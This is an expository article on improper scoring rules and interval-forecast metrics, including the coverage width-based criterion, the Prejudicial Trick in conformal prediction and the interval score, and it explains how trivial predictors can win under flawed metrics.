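# How trivial predictors beat serious models under improper scoring rules

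## What a scoring rule is and when it is proper

A scoring rule is a function that assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Meteorologists developed scoring rules to check weather forecasts, and people now also use them to rank tournament forecasters and machine-learning models. Statisticians call a scoring rule improper if forecasters can expect a better score by reporting probabilities other than the ones they believe. Under an improper rule, a predictor that uses no information about the task can rank above a method that uses such information.

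The defect is easy to miss because improper rules often look reasonable. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) examined 16,015 records of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000. Each record held the observed pressure and five 48-hour forecasts from separate runs of a weather model. The five forecasts were too close together. Their mean typically missed the observation by 3.30 millibars, but their typical spread was only 2.13. Turning them into a bell curve that reflects the actual uncertainty therefore requires widening the spread by a factor of about 3.30/2.13, or 1.55.

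Gneiting and Raftery then found which widening factor gave the best average score under each of six scoring rules. The best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41 under the four proper rules, but 0.05 and 0.02 under the two improper ones. A factor of 0.05 gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a millibar, roughly a thirtieth of the forecasts' actual error.

The two improper rules are the linear score and the probability score. The linear score is the height of the forecast curve at the pressure that occurred, and the probability score is the probability that the forecast put within one millibar of that pressure. Higher is better for both. The expected linear score is the average height of the true curve, weighted by the forecast, so a forecast that puts all its probability where the true curve is highest has a better expected score than the true distribution.

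### The terms

A predictor is any procedure that returns a prediction for a case. It can be a person, a weather model, a neural network, or a line of code that always prints 1. The prediction may be a single answer or a probabilistic forecast, which is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. For a yes/no event, the distribution is given by one number p, the probability of "yes".

A metric is any number that evaluators compute from predictions and outcomes to compare predictors. A scoring rule is a metric that scores one probabilistic forecast against one outcome at a time, and evaluators then average the scores over many cases. A metric that depends on how all the forecasts rank against each other can't be computed one case at a time like this. A baseline is a simple reference method that a serious model ought to beat.

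Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Three scoring rules for yes/no events will do for most of what follows:

- The Brier score is (p − y)², the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower is better.
- The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened: log p if the event happens, log(1 − p) if it does not. Higher is better.
- The absolute error is |p − y|. Lower is better.

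According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the forecasting site Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. Papers differ on whether a high score is good or bad. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, while most newer papers treat them as penalties, so a reader comparing them has to flip the signs.

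### Expected score and propriety

Suppose the event has probability q and the forecaster reports p. Write S(p, 1) for the score if the event happens and S(p, 0) for the score if it does not. The expected score is then

S(p, q) = q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0).

A scoring rule is proper if, for every q, no report has a better expected score than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. It is improper if, for some q, some report other than p = q has a better expected score. The same definitions apply to forecasts of temperatures, prices or anything else, with whole distributions in place of p and q.

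There are two ways to read q. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, insist that q is the forecaster's own belief, and that calling it the true probability is misleading because two forecasters can hold different beliefs about the same event. On that reading, propriety is about incentives. They use "hedging" for reporting any p that differs from q, whether out of caution or exaggeration, and a proper rule is one under which hedging never improves the expected score. Evaluators of models usually take q to be the distribution that generates the data, as Waghmare and Ziegel do when they discuss estimation. The algebra is the same. The second reading matters because an improper rule can cause problems even when nobody is dishonest. In the pressure case, an adjustable setting was chosen by a rule, and no forecaster had anything to gain.

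The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes a few lines. Put the two possible scores into the formula and multiply out:

S(p, q) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which measures how uncertain the event is. The remaining term, (p − q)², is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. So an honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty, and any other forecast increases it by the square of its distance from q.

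For the log score, the expected value is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive below p = q, zero at p = q and negative above it, so the log score is strictly proper, like the Brier score. Unlike the Brier score, it gives minus infinity to a forecaster who assigns probability 0 to something that then happens.

Absolute error comes apart under the same treatment. Its expected value is

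S(p, q) = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q),

a straight line in p. A line has no minimum in the middle, so the best report always sits at one end: 1 if q is above one half, 0 if q is below it. Only at exactly one half does the report make no difference.

Take q = 0.7, say a 70% chance of rain, with natural logarithms for the log score:

| Report p | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
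| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and lower scores are better. Under absolute error, the honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.30. The expected score falls steadily as the forecast moves from 0.7 to 1. Under the Brier score, the honest forecast does better, with an expected score of 0.21 compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

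You cannot tell whether a rule is improper from the scores that honest forecasters get. Brier's original score adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which makes it twice the squared error for "rain" alone. Under this score, an honest forecaster with q = 0.7 expects 0.42, the same as under absolute error, which is improper. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) point out in *Properization* that the two rules give honest forecasters the same expected score at every q.

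The difference shows up only when honest reports are compared with false ones. When the expected penalty is plotted against q, honest reports trace an arch, 2q(1 − q). Any fixed report p gives a straight line, because its expected penalty is linear in q. Under Brier's rule, each line touches the arch at q = p and stays above it everywhere else, so no fixed report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one. Under absolute error, the lines cut through the arch. At q = 0.7, for example, the report "1" has an expected penalty of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for the honest report.

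Conversely, using the tangent lines of any smooth, strictly concave curve as the scores gives a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many such rules.

### Degenerate predictors and baselines

A degenerate predictor ignores its input, or gives empty, extreme, constant or random outputs, so its outputs carry no information about the case being predicted. Examples include a program that always prints 1, a random number generator, and a program that returns a blank.

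Baselines are also simple, but a good baseline contains information. Jolliffe and Stephenson discuss the usual reference forecasts in meteorology. Persistence forecasts that the next period will be like the current one. It is crude, but it uses an observation and has some skill in most situations. Climatology always forecasts the long-run frequency of the event. It is close to a trivial predictor, since a constant forecast is the same on wet days and dry days. It counts as a baseline because somebody had to get the frequency from the records, and because it is the honest report of a person who knows only those records.

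Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave an example that shows how climatology scores under a proper rule. He listed ten actual rain forecasts, for occasions on which it rained three times. On his doubled scale they scored 0.19. A constant forecast of 0.3, the observed frequency, would have scored 0.42, a constant 0.2 would have scored 0.44, and a certain "no rain" every time would have scored 0.60. Brier advised forecasters with no skill to give the climatological probabilities rather than name the most frequent outcome every time. Under absolute error, however, always forecasting "no rain" does better than the constant 0.3 on the same ten occasions, with an average error of 0.30 compared with 0.42.

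A model that loses to a baseline such as climatology under the Brier score, over enough cases, has a problem, but when a model loses to a degenerate predictor such as "always print 1" under absolute error, the problem may well lie in the metric.

Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that, for yes/no events, no proper rule that averages over individual cases can give every uninformed forecast the same expected score, which would have provided a single zero point for skill. A forecasting system can therefore lose to climatology and still beat random probabilities, and whether it "has skill" depends on which reference one picks. They regard propriety as more fundamental than equal scores for uninformed forecasts, which seems right, because an evaluator can always report which reference forecast was used, whereas a rule that favours false reports spoils the comparison with every reference.

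### Three ways for a score to mislead

A trivial predictor can score best for three different reasons, which people often confuse. A made-up example illustrates the first two. Suppose it rains on 70% of days, and an informed forecaster can distinguish the third of days when the chance of rain is 0.9 from the rest, when it is 0.6. The table compares this forecaster with one who gives the base rate every day and with a program that always prints 1. Alongside the two familiar scores, it gives the misclassification error, which is the share of wrong answers after each forecast is turned into a yes or a no at a threshold of one half.

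| Predictor | Absolute error | Brier score | Misclassification error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informed: 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Base rate: 0.7 every day | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Program: 1 every day | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the absolute error column, the program wins, and the informed forecaster can only match it by rounding every forecast up to 1, which discards the information that made the forecasts useful. The score is improper because it rewards this misreporting. Improper scores can reward claiming too much certainty or too little, and Brehmer and Gneiting discuss an example of each. Both rules start from the squared error of the forecast's mean. The first, a criterion that statisticians have used to choose between models, adds the forecast's variance, so the best report claims no uncertainty. The second divides by the variance, so a forecaster can always improve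 the expected score by claiming to be less certain, and there is no best report.

In the misclassification column, nobody gains by lying, so the rule is proper. But it does not distinguish the informed forecaster from the program, because forecasts of 0.6 and 1 both count as "yes". Brehmer and Gneiting maintain that misclassification error is proper though not strictly proper, contrary to claims on blogs that it is improper, and that it still has serious limitations as a measure of performance. Border notes in *Convexity and incentive design* that even a constant is a proper scoring rule. If everyone gets a 5 whatever they report, nobody has a reason to lie, but the score gives no information about the quality of the forecasts.

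The remaining failure is a faulty grader, which can't be detected by examining the scoring rule's formula. Suppose the evaluators choose the Brier score, but their script assigns a penalty of zero to a missing forecast. A program that returns nothing then gets a perfect score. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the leaderboard doesn't show the score that the rule gives. A wrong answer key and a test harness that leaks the answers are also grader faults.

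The remedy depends on the type of failure. An improper rule needs a replacement or a mathematical repair, for which properization is the general method. A proper rule that does not distinguish between different forecasts needs a strictly proper rule to replace or supplement it. A faulty grader needs debugging, because a better formula will not fix it.

A scoring rule is proper only relative to a class of forecasts and outcomes, and it can lose that property when applied to another kind of data. Gneiting and Raftery report an example from a forecasting challenge held at a workshop in Southampton in April 2005. The organisers used the log score on continuous probability curves, for which it is strictly proper, but some of the quantities could take only certain values. Contestants could gain by placing very tall, thin spikes on exactly those values. One could call the rule improper for that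 task or blame the way the organisers applied it. Scoring only the probabilities of the permitted values removes the problem.

### Where the idea came from

Weather forecasters gave rough probabilities long before anyone had a sound way to score them. Border traces the practice to W. E. Cooke in Western Australia in 1905. An American critic, E. B. Garriott, objected that the public wanted unequivocal forecasts.

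Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wrote in 1950 that the checking of forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century. He worried that forecasters might choose forecasts to improve their scores, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. He wanted a scheme that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way, and thought that probability forecasts made one possible. A section of the Bureau had already tried his score for several months on six-hour rain forecasts. Brier attributed some of the early criticism to disillusionment at how seldom anyone could forecast rain with much confidence.

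Sources disagree about how much Brier proved. Waghmare and Ziegel credit him with the first scoring rule that forecasters could not game by being dishonest, and with showing that it encourages honest probabilities. Border finds Brier's argument hard to follow and credits the statistician I. J. Good with the first proof of strict propriety, for the log score. Brier's paper does work out the best constant forecast, which takes much the same algebra as the proof above, but it doesn't define propriety in general. Waghmare and Ziegel credit that definition to John McCarthy in 1956. He also characterised all strictly proper rules for a finite set of outcomes, in essence the tangent-line picture, though Border notes that he gave no proof. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) generalised the result. The word "proper" seems to come from Winkler and Murphy in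 1968, as far as Gneiting and Raftery could tell.

### What propriety does not guarantee

Under a proper scoring rule, the true probability has the best expected score, but propriety does not determine how wrong forecasts rank against each other. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%, and two forecasters report 0 and 5%. The Brier score favours the report of 0 because it is closer to the truth. The log score favours 5% because a report of 0 scores minus infinity if the event happens. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so the choice of rule has to depend on what the forecasts are for.

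The guarantee also concerns long-run averages, and real evaluations are finite. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% each day. On a single day, a forecaster who says 1 gets a better Brier score than one who honestly says 0.7 whenever it rains, which is 70% of the time. Over many days, the forecaster who says 1 scores better only if it rains on more than 85% of them. That happens about 15% of the time over ten independent days and almost never over a hundred. Smaller exaggerations take longer to detect. A forecaster who says 0.8 scores better than the honest one if it rains on more than 75% of days, which still happens about 11% of the time over a hundred days.

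## Prediction intervals judged by coverage and width

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. For example, a wind farm operator may want a range that contains tomorrow's output nine times in ten. The natural check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. But high coverage alone is easy to achieve, because a range from zero to the farm's maximum output contains every outcome. Evaluators therefore also consider width, and when two methods have the right coverage, they prefer the one with narrower intervals.

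Judging prediction intervals by coverage and average width works as long as every interval is a good-faith estimate. But both measures are computed over the whole data set, so a predictor can issue uselessly wide intervals for most cases and uselessly narrow ones for the rest, and still score well on both.

### The coverage width-based criterion

Abbas Khosravi and co-authors combined coverage and width into one number, the coverage width-based criterion (CWC). They used it to tune and compare models that forecast electricity demand, electricity prices and wind power. The journal that published two of the wind-power papers later published criticism of them. *Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm power generation forecasts* (Khosravi, Nahavandi and Creighton, 2013) studied two ways of getting intervals from neural networks. *Combined nonparametric prediction intervals for wind power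 generation* (Khosravi and Nahavandi, 2013) merged the intervals from a group of networks.

Write w for the average width of the intervals, c for the target coverage and b for the coverage that the intervals actually achieved. In the form given by Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, the criterion is

CWC = w, if b ≥ c,

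CWC = w · (1 + e^(η(c − b))), if b < c.

Lower is better. The user picks η, a positive number, and a larger η makes a shortfall in coverage more expensive.

The average width w multiplies the whole CWC expression, so if every interval is a single point, the CWC is 0 regardless of coverage or η. This is the best possible score, because widths can't be negative. A program that outputs "exactly 0.5" for every case gets this score and beats every method that ever issues an interval with positive width.

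Banning widths of exactly zero would not help much. With a target of 90% and η = 10, the score multiplies the width of intervals that cover nothing by about 8,100, so they still beat intervals with 90% coverage if they are one ten-thousandth as wide. With a larger η, they would have to be narrower to win, but some width above zero would still be narrow enough.

The CWC is also discontinuous at the target coverage. When coverage falls just below the target, the exponential term is about 1, so the score doubles. Even if a forecaster's 90% intervals are exactly right, they will contain fewer than 900 of 1,000 independent outcomes a little under half the time, and the CWC will then at least double by chance.

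### The 2014 counterexample

An evaluator would probably notice a predictor with zero coverage. Pinson and Tastu's argument is harder to dismiss because it uses a predictor that hits the target coverage.

They consider outcomes between 0 and 1 with density 12(x − ½)². Most outcomes fall near 0 or 1, and almost none near the middle. The probability of an outcome below x is 4(x − ½)³ + ½. Setting this to 0.05 and 0.95 gives the true central 90% interval, [0.017, 0.983]. Its coverage is exactly 90%, so its CWC equals its width, 0.966.

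For each case, the rival predictor gives the full range [0, 1] with probability 0.9 and the single point 0.5 otherwise. The full range always contains the outcome and the point never does, so coverage is 90%. The average width is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the CWC is also 0.9. The random predictor therefore beats the true distribution, which has a CWC of 0.966.

This also works without random numbers. A program that gives a point for every tenth case and [0, 1] for the rest covers exactly 90% of any data set whose size is a multiple of ten, so it never gets the doubling that the honest forecaster gets about half the time.

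The CWC is not strictly a scoring rule, because computing it requires more than one forecast and outcome, but Pinson and Tastu still call it improper. They conclude that comparisons based on it can't establish which of two methods is better, and they point out that proper alternatives already existed.

The random predictor wins because of the shape of the distribution. Any single interval with 90% coverage has to stretch across the nearly empty middle to reach both ends, which makes it almost as wide as the full range. Going from 90% to 100% coverage then adds only 0.034 to the width. A forecaster who could name a set in two pieces would instead leave out the stretch from 0.268 to 0.732, which holds just 10% of the probability. The remaining two pieces have a total length of about 0.54. The random predictor therefore beats any single interval with 90% coverage but loses easily to an honest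 forecast in this more suitable format.

The journal printed this criticism alongside a second one by Wan, Xu and colleagues (2014), *Discussion of “Combined Nonparametric Prediction Intervals for Wind Power Generation”*. Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) answered both in *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”*. Their abstract says the dispute is about whether the CWC is suitable for a comprehensive evaluation of intervals from neural networks. How often a real network would end up near such a degenerate solution is debatable, but the counterexample follows arithmetically from the definition.

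### Conformal prediction and the Prejudicial Trick

Many researchers avoid a combined formula and report coverage and average width side by side. This is the usual practice in conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed coverage. The plain version for numerical outcomes works like this:

1. Split the data into a training part and a calibration part.
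2. Train a model on the training part.
3. Record how far the model's prediction is from the outcome for each calibration case.
4. For 90% intervals, find the distance q that about 90% of these errors do not exceed.
5. For a new case, report the prediction plus or minus q.

The coverage guarantee holds if the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It holds even for a bad model, but the intervals will be wide. Since every conformal method has this coverage by construction, researchers compete to produce narrower intervals.

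Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, show how to win that competition without improving anything. They call their procedure the Prejudicial Trick. It takes an existing conformal method, a target coverage c and a probability p between c and 1. For each new case:

1. With probability 1 − p, report a blank: the model's single predicted value for a numerical outcome, or the empty set for a choice among labels.
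2. Otherwise run the conformal method at the higher coverage level c/p and report its interval.

The procedure gives intervals to a share p of cases and covers at least c/p of those, so overall coverage is at least p × c/p = c. For a 90% target with p = 0.96, it leaves 4% of cases blank and gives the rest intervals at the 93.75% level.

In the paper's introductory example, two doctors estimate how long patients will take to recover. Past data show that 60% of patients recover within 4 years and 80% within 5. Alice tells everyone "0 to 4 years". Bob tells three quarters of his patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 to 0 years", choosing at random. Both have 60% coverage (for Bob, 0.75 × 80%), but Bob's average width is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 years, against Alice's 4. Judged by coverage and average width, the two standard measures, Bob is the better forecaster, although he tells a quarter of his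 patients that they will recover immediately.

Checking coverage within subgroups of patients, the usual advice for finding hidden failures, doesn't catch Bob, because he picks the blanks without looking at the patient. Min and colleagues prove that if the original method has the right coverage for every kind of case, so does the tricked version. Where the original method's coverage is too low in some group, the tricked version can even look better. In their comparisons on five data sets, coverage in the worst-served group rose in 12 out of 15 groupings, in one case from 0.755 to 0.818, because moving to a higher nominal level helped the badly covered cases more than the blanks hurt them.

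### When mixing wins

Both examples mix wide intervals with blanks, and a single condition tells when that pays. Let L(c) be the average width that a method needs for coverage c. To reach the same coverage by mixing, choose a higher level h, use intervals at that level for a share c/h of the cases, and blank the rest. The average width is then (c/h) · L(h). This is smaller than L(c) exactly when

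L(h)/h < L(c)/c.

The ratio L(c)/c is the width per unit of coverage. Mixing reduces average width if this ratio is lower at some level above the target than at the target itself. Min and colleagues state an equivalent condition and add a local version for smooth curves. Mixing works if L(c)/c exceeds the slope of L at c, so that the next bit of coverage adds less width per unit than the average so far.

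| Case | Target level | Width per unit of coverage | Higher level | Width per unit of coverage | Does mixing win? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pinson and Tastu's density | 90% | 1.07 | 100% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Alice and Bob | 60% | 6.67 years | 80% | 6.25 years | Yes |
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 1 | 90% | 3.66 | 95% | 4.13 | No |

Min and colleagues prove that, for the normal distribution, mixing empty intervals with wider ones does not reduce the average width at any coverage level. The density falls away from the centre, so each additional point of coverage adds more width than the one before. The central 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, while reaching 90% coverage by mixing empty intervals with 95% intervals gives an average width of 3.71.

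The same argument applies to any distribution with a single peak at the centre of the interval. A uniform distribution gives a tie. The trick works only if much of the probability lies away from the centre, which can happen because the outcomes fall into clusters or because the model has put the interval in the wrong place.

The trick helps only when the model's predictions are far off in a consistent direction. Suppose a model's errors are normal but their average, the bias, is some distance from zero. A conformal interval around the prediction must reach across that distance before it covers much, and after that, extra coverage requires little extra width. At the 90% level, the trick starts to help when the bias is nearly four times the standard deviation of the errors. With p = 0.96, the bias has to be close to five standard deviations.

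### What the experiments found

The experiments of Min and colleagues are consistent with this. Their synthetic data follow a straight-line relationship with noise in two clusters, one well above the line and one equally far below, each with a standard deviation of 1. With 4% blanks, the average width fell from 22.89 to 22.61 at the 90% level and from 21.89 to 21.26 at the 80% level, with no loss of coverage. As in the 2014 example, a set in two pieces would be much shorter than the intervals with or without blanks. Two pieces of about 3.3 each, one over each cluster, would cover 90% with a total length of about 6.6.

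They also ran the trick on ten real data sets, on subjects such as medical spending, bicycle hire, blog comments and concrete strength. It gave shorter intervals on nine. The largest reductions were 4 to 5%, for instance from 20.46 to 19.59 on the bicycle data. On one of the nine, the reduction was 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.18 between runs, so eight of ten would be a fairer count.

These results depend on a constant bias that Min and colleagues added to the labels to simulate a model that fits badly. On the bicycle data the bias was 10, and an interval that starts out 10 units off centre has to be about 20 wide just to reach the outcomes, which accounts for nearly all of the 20.46. Checking the average error would reveal the bias, and subtracting that average would shorten the intervals far more than the trick does. When Min and colleagues raised the bias to 40, blanking 4% of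 cases cut the average width from 80.46 to 77.29. That is close to the most the trick can save, because blanking 4% of cases can't cut the average by more than 4%.

A variant that used very short intervals instead of single points also gave a shorter average on all ten data sets. The effect also appeared in classification. With nine image classifiers, whose outputs the experimenters had also shifted, the average number of labels in a prediction set fell by 2 to 4%. Those sets held about 300 labels per photograph, too many to be of much use with or without the trick. Stronger evidence comes from a test on ten other published measures of how informative a set of labels is, where the tricked version scored better on seven.

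Min and colleagues present the trick as a warning. They say that it does not always work, but argue that one realistic setting in which it does is enough to show the risk. They don't claim that any existing method gets its short intervals this way. The most similar method they discuss is localised conformal prediction, which divides each error by an estimate of how hard the case is, so that easy cases get narrow intervals. If that estimate were pure noise that jumped between two values, one of them almost zero, the method would be the same as the trick. A researcher who retrained a noisy estimate many times and reported the run with the shortest intervals would partly reproduce the trick, possibly without realising it.

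### Catching the trick

To detect this kind of gain, Min and colleagues propose a diagnostic called interval stability. It measures how much the interval's width varies when the method is run many times on the same input with the calibration data fixed, and it averages that variance over inputs. Despite the name, a higher value means less stable intervals. Alice scores 0. Each of Bob's patients gets an interval of width 5 with probability 0.75 and width 0 otherwise, so Bob scores 0.75 × 0.25 × 5² ≈ 4.7.

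On the ten real data sets, plain conformal prediction always scored 0 and the tricked version scored between 0.58 and 1.26. The size of these scores is hard to interpret, because the paper's own formula, p(1 − p) times the mean squared width, should give about 15 when 4% of intervals that are 20 wide are blanked, but the value reported for the bicycle data is 0.58. Localised conformal prediction, retrained for each run, scored between 0.01 and 1.41, and on two data sets it scored higher than the tricked version. A positive score therefore shows that the widths depend partly on chance, but not whether chance is what makes them short. Min and colleagues say much the same and offer the measure as a supplement to coverage and width.

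A bigger weakness is that the trick doesn't need randomness. Bob could give the interval "0 to 0" to every patient whose record number ends in 00 through 24. Each patient would get the same answer however often they asked, so interval stability would be 0. A deterministic cheat would therefore pass, though Min and colleagues accurately describe a value of 0 as a pass on this one test.

A more direct check is to compute coverage separately for intervals of different widths. Bob's "0 to 5" intervals contain 80% of outcomes and his "0 to 0" intervals contain none, although he claims 60% for both. This is true whether he picks the blanks at random or by record number. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, mention earlier proposals to group intervals by length. They define a stronger requirement, auto-calibration, which applies to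 each set of cases that received the same interval. The outcome should fall below the interval with probability α/2 and above it with the same probability, where α is 1 minus the target coverage. Ordinary coverage is much weaker because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

### The interval score

Checks like these can expose a bad method, but they don't rank good ones. Ranking those requires a score that combines width with a penalty for misses, and the obvious ways of combining them fail. Suppose we add the two instead of multiplying them as the CWC does, and score each interval by λ times its width, minus 1 if it contains the outcome. Lower scores are better. For a normal outcome with standard deviation σ, the true 90% interval has an expected score of 3.29λσ − 0.9. A single point scores 0, so it wins once λσ exceeds about 0.27. A value of λ that works for a calm series therefore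 fails for a volatile one. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, call this problem Casella's paradox, after a 1993 paper by George Casella and two co-authors.

The interval score avoids the paradox by taking into account how far an outcome misses the interval. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, trace it to a 1972 paper by R. L. Winkler. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, it is

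- u − l, if y is inside the interval
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y), if y is below it
- (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u), if y is above it.

Lower scores are better. At the 90% level α is 0.1, so each unit of distance outside the interval adds 20 to the score. Distance and width both grow with the volatility of the series, so the balance between them stays the same.

The interval score rewards honest reporting. Raising the upper end of a 90% interval by a tiny amount increases the width term by that amount, but reduces the penalty by 20 times that amount if the outcome lies above the interval. The change therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of an outcome above the interval is greater than 5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best report runs from the 5% quantile (the value that the outcome falls below with probability 5%) to the 95% quantile. Allen and colleagues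 write the interval score, up to a constant factor, as the sum of two scores, one for each quantile.

Here is the 2014 example under both measures, with three more predictors for comparison. The CWC column assumes that coverage is exactly as expected.

| Predictor | Average width | Coverage | CWC | Expected interval score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True central interval, [0.017, 0.983] | 0.966 | 90% | 0.966 | 0.98 |
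| One-sided interval, [0.036, 1] | 0.964 | 90% | 0.964 | 1.00 |
| [0, 1] every time | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| [0, 1] nine times in ten, otherwise the point 0.5 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.9 | 1.65 |
| The point 0.5 every time | 0 | 0% | 0 | 7.50 |

Outcomes lie 0.375 from 0.5 on average, so the average penalty for a blank is 20 × 0.375 = 7.5, which gives the figure of 1.65 as 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.5. The true interval has a width of 0.965 before the endpoints are rounded and an average penalty of 0.017. The CWC ranks the constant point first and the random predictor second, while the interval score ranks them last and second to last.

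Alice also beats Bob under the interval score. The data don't show how recovery times are distributed within the first 4 years or beyond 5, but for any such distribution, Bob's expected score is at least 0.25 years worse than Alice's, provided the average recovery time is finite.

No mixture of intervals can beat the true central interval in expected interval score, because the interval score scores each case separately. A blank gets its full penalty on the case where it occurs, and spare coverage on another case can't offset it. If a predictor picks intervals at random, each one it might pick has an expected score no better than that of the true central interval, so the average can't be better either. The CWC does let spare coverage on one case offset a blank on another, and so does reporting coverage and width side by side.

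Allen and colleagues split the expected interval score into three parts: uncertainty, minus discrimination, plus miscalibration. Uncertainty is the score of the best interval that ignores all information about the individual case, which is 0.98 in the 2014 example. Discrimination is the improvement available from the information in the issued intervals. Miscalibration is the loss from not using that information correctly. The random predictor chooses its interval independently of the outcome, so its discrimination is 0, and the 0.67 by which its score of 1.65 exceeds the uncertainty is all miscalibration. Nobody can compute this split exactly on real data, so Allen and colleagues estimate a slightly weaker version of it by regression.

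### Unequal tails and shortest intervals

The one-sided interval in the table has the right coverage and is slightly shorter than the true central interval, yet it scores worse. This is because the interval score favors the equal-tailed 90% interval, with 5% of the probability on each side. The main objection to the score stems from this, since a forecaster who aims for a different 90% interval will score worse than one who aims for the equal-tailed one.

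Askanazi and colleagues imagine a researcher who receives two long series of intervals labelled "90%" and doesn't know how the forecasters chose the endpoints. They show how badly the interval score can go wrong in this situation, using 75% intervals for a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10, which peaks at 0 and has a tail to the right. One forecaster reports the shortest interval with 75% coverage, which starts at 0 and has a width of 0.13. The other aims for the equal-tailed interval but gets both ends wrong, and the resulting interval has a width of 0.19 and only 70% coverage. The second interval still gets the better expected score, 0.26 against 0.29.

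Part of this objection can easily be answered by specifying in advance which quantiles forecasters should report. The quantiles need not be symmetric. As Askanazi and colleagues themselves note, the score can penalize misses below and above the interval differently, and each choice of penalties corresponds to a particular pair of quantiles. Competitions can specify the quantiles because they write their own instructions. Brehmer and Gneiting note that the M4 and M5 forecasting competitions, a global energy forecasting competition and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub all used versions of the interval score. (The Hub's weighted interval score, an average over several levels, comes up again with forecasting contests.) Brehmer and Gneiting also support this choice by showing that, among the scores that suit equal-tailed intervals, the interval score is essentially the only one that treats misses above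 and below alike and doesn't change when every value shifts by the same amount.

What if the evaluator really wants the shortest interval? Then the obvious response would be to design a score for that, and for broad classes of distributions Brehmer and Gneiting prove that none exists. One of their examples, taken from earlier work by Rafael Frongillo and Ian Kash, shows why. Consider two distributions at the 90% level:

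- A spreads 90% of its probability evenly over [0, 1] and the other 10% over [2, 5]. Its shortest 90% interval is [0, 1].
- B spreads 90% evenly over [0, 2] and the other 10% over [2, 5]. Its shortest 90% interval is [0, 2].

Any blend of A and B that includes some B puts less than 90% probability on [0, 1], so its shortest 90% interval is [0, 2]. If some score always made the shortest interval the unique best report, [0, 1] would have the better expected score under A, and [0, 2] would under B. The difference between the two expected scores is linear in the share of B, so it must be zero at some blend between A and B. At that blend the two intervals tie, although only [0, 2] is correct. This contradicts the assumption, so no score can always make the shortest interval the unique best report.

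In *Forecast evaluation of quantiles, prediction intervals, and other set-valued functionals*, Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2021) reach the same conclusion for a somewhat different class of distributions. The conclusion also holds if the forecaster has to list every shortest interval when there are several. However, Brehmer and Gneiting's general result requires distributions with gaps, meaning stretches with no probability. When they wrote, it was still an open problem whether a suitable score exists for mixtures of normal distributions, which have no gaps.

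An evaluator who cares about concentration can fix the interval's width and ask each forecaster to place it where it is most likely to contain the outcome. Counting hits is then a sound score, and Brehmer and Gneiting prove that it is essentially the only one. Fixing the width removes the trade-off between coverage and width that the CWC and the Prejudicial Trick depend on, but the forecasts no longer show how uncertain the outcome is.

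Counts and other whole-number outcomes also pose a smaller problem. If an outcome is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the intervals [1, 2], [0, 2], [1, 3] and [0, 3] all have an expected interval score of 3 as 80% intervals, although their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%. The score gives no basis for choosing among them, but it doesn't reward a wrong answer, since all four are equal-tailed intervals under the usual definition of a quantile.

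Askanazi and colleagues conclude that forecasters should report full probability distributions instead of intervals, because proper scores are available for them. Brehmer and Gneiting also regard full distributions as the gold standard, but they defend equal-tailed intervals as a workable format. Their position seems stronger when the evaluator can tell forecasters which quantiles to report, because that removes the ambiguity the beta example depends on. An evaluator who has inherited two sets of intervals labelled "90%" and can't ask how the forecasters made them doesn't have that option. They can still report coverage, width and coverage by width, but may have to leave the two methods unranked.

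## Altered probability scores and prize rules in forecasting contests

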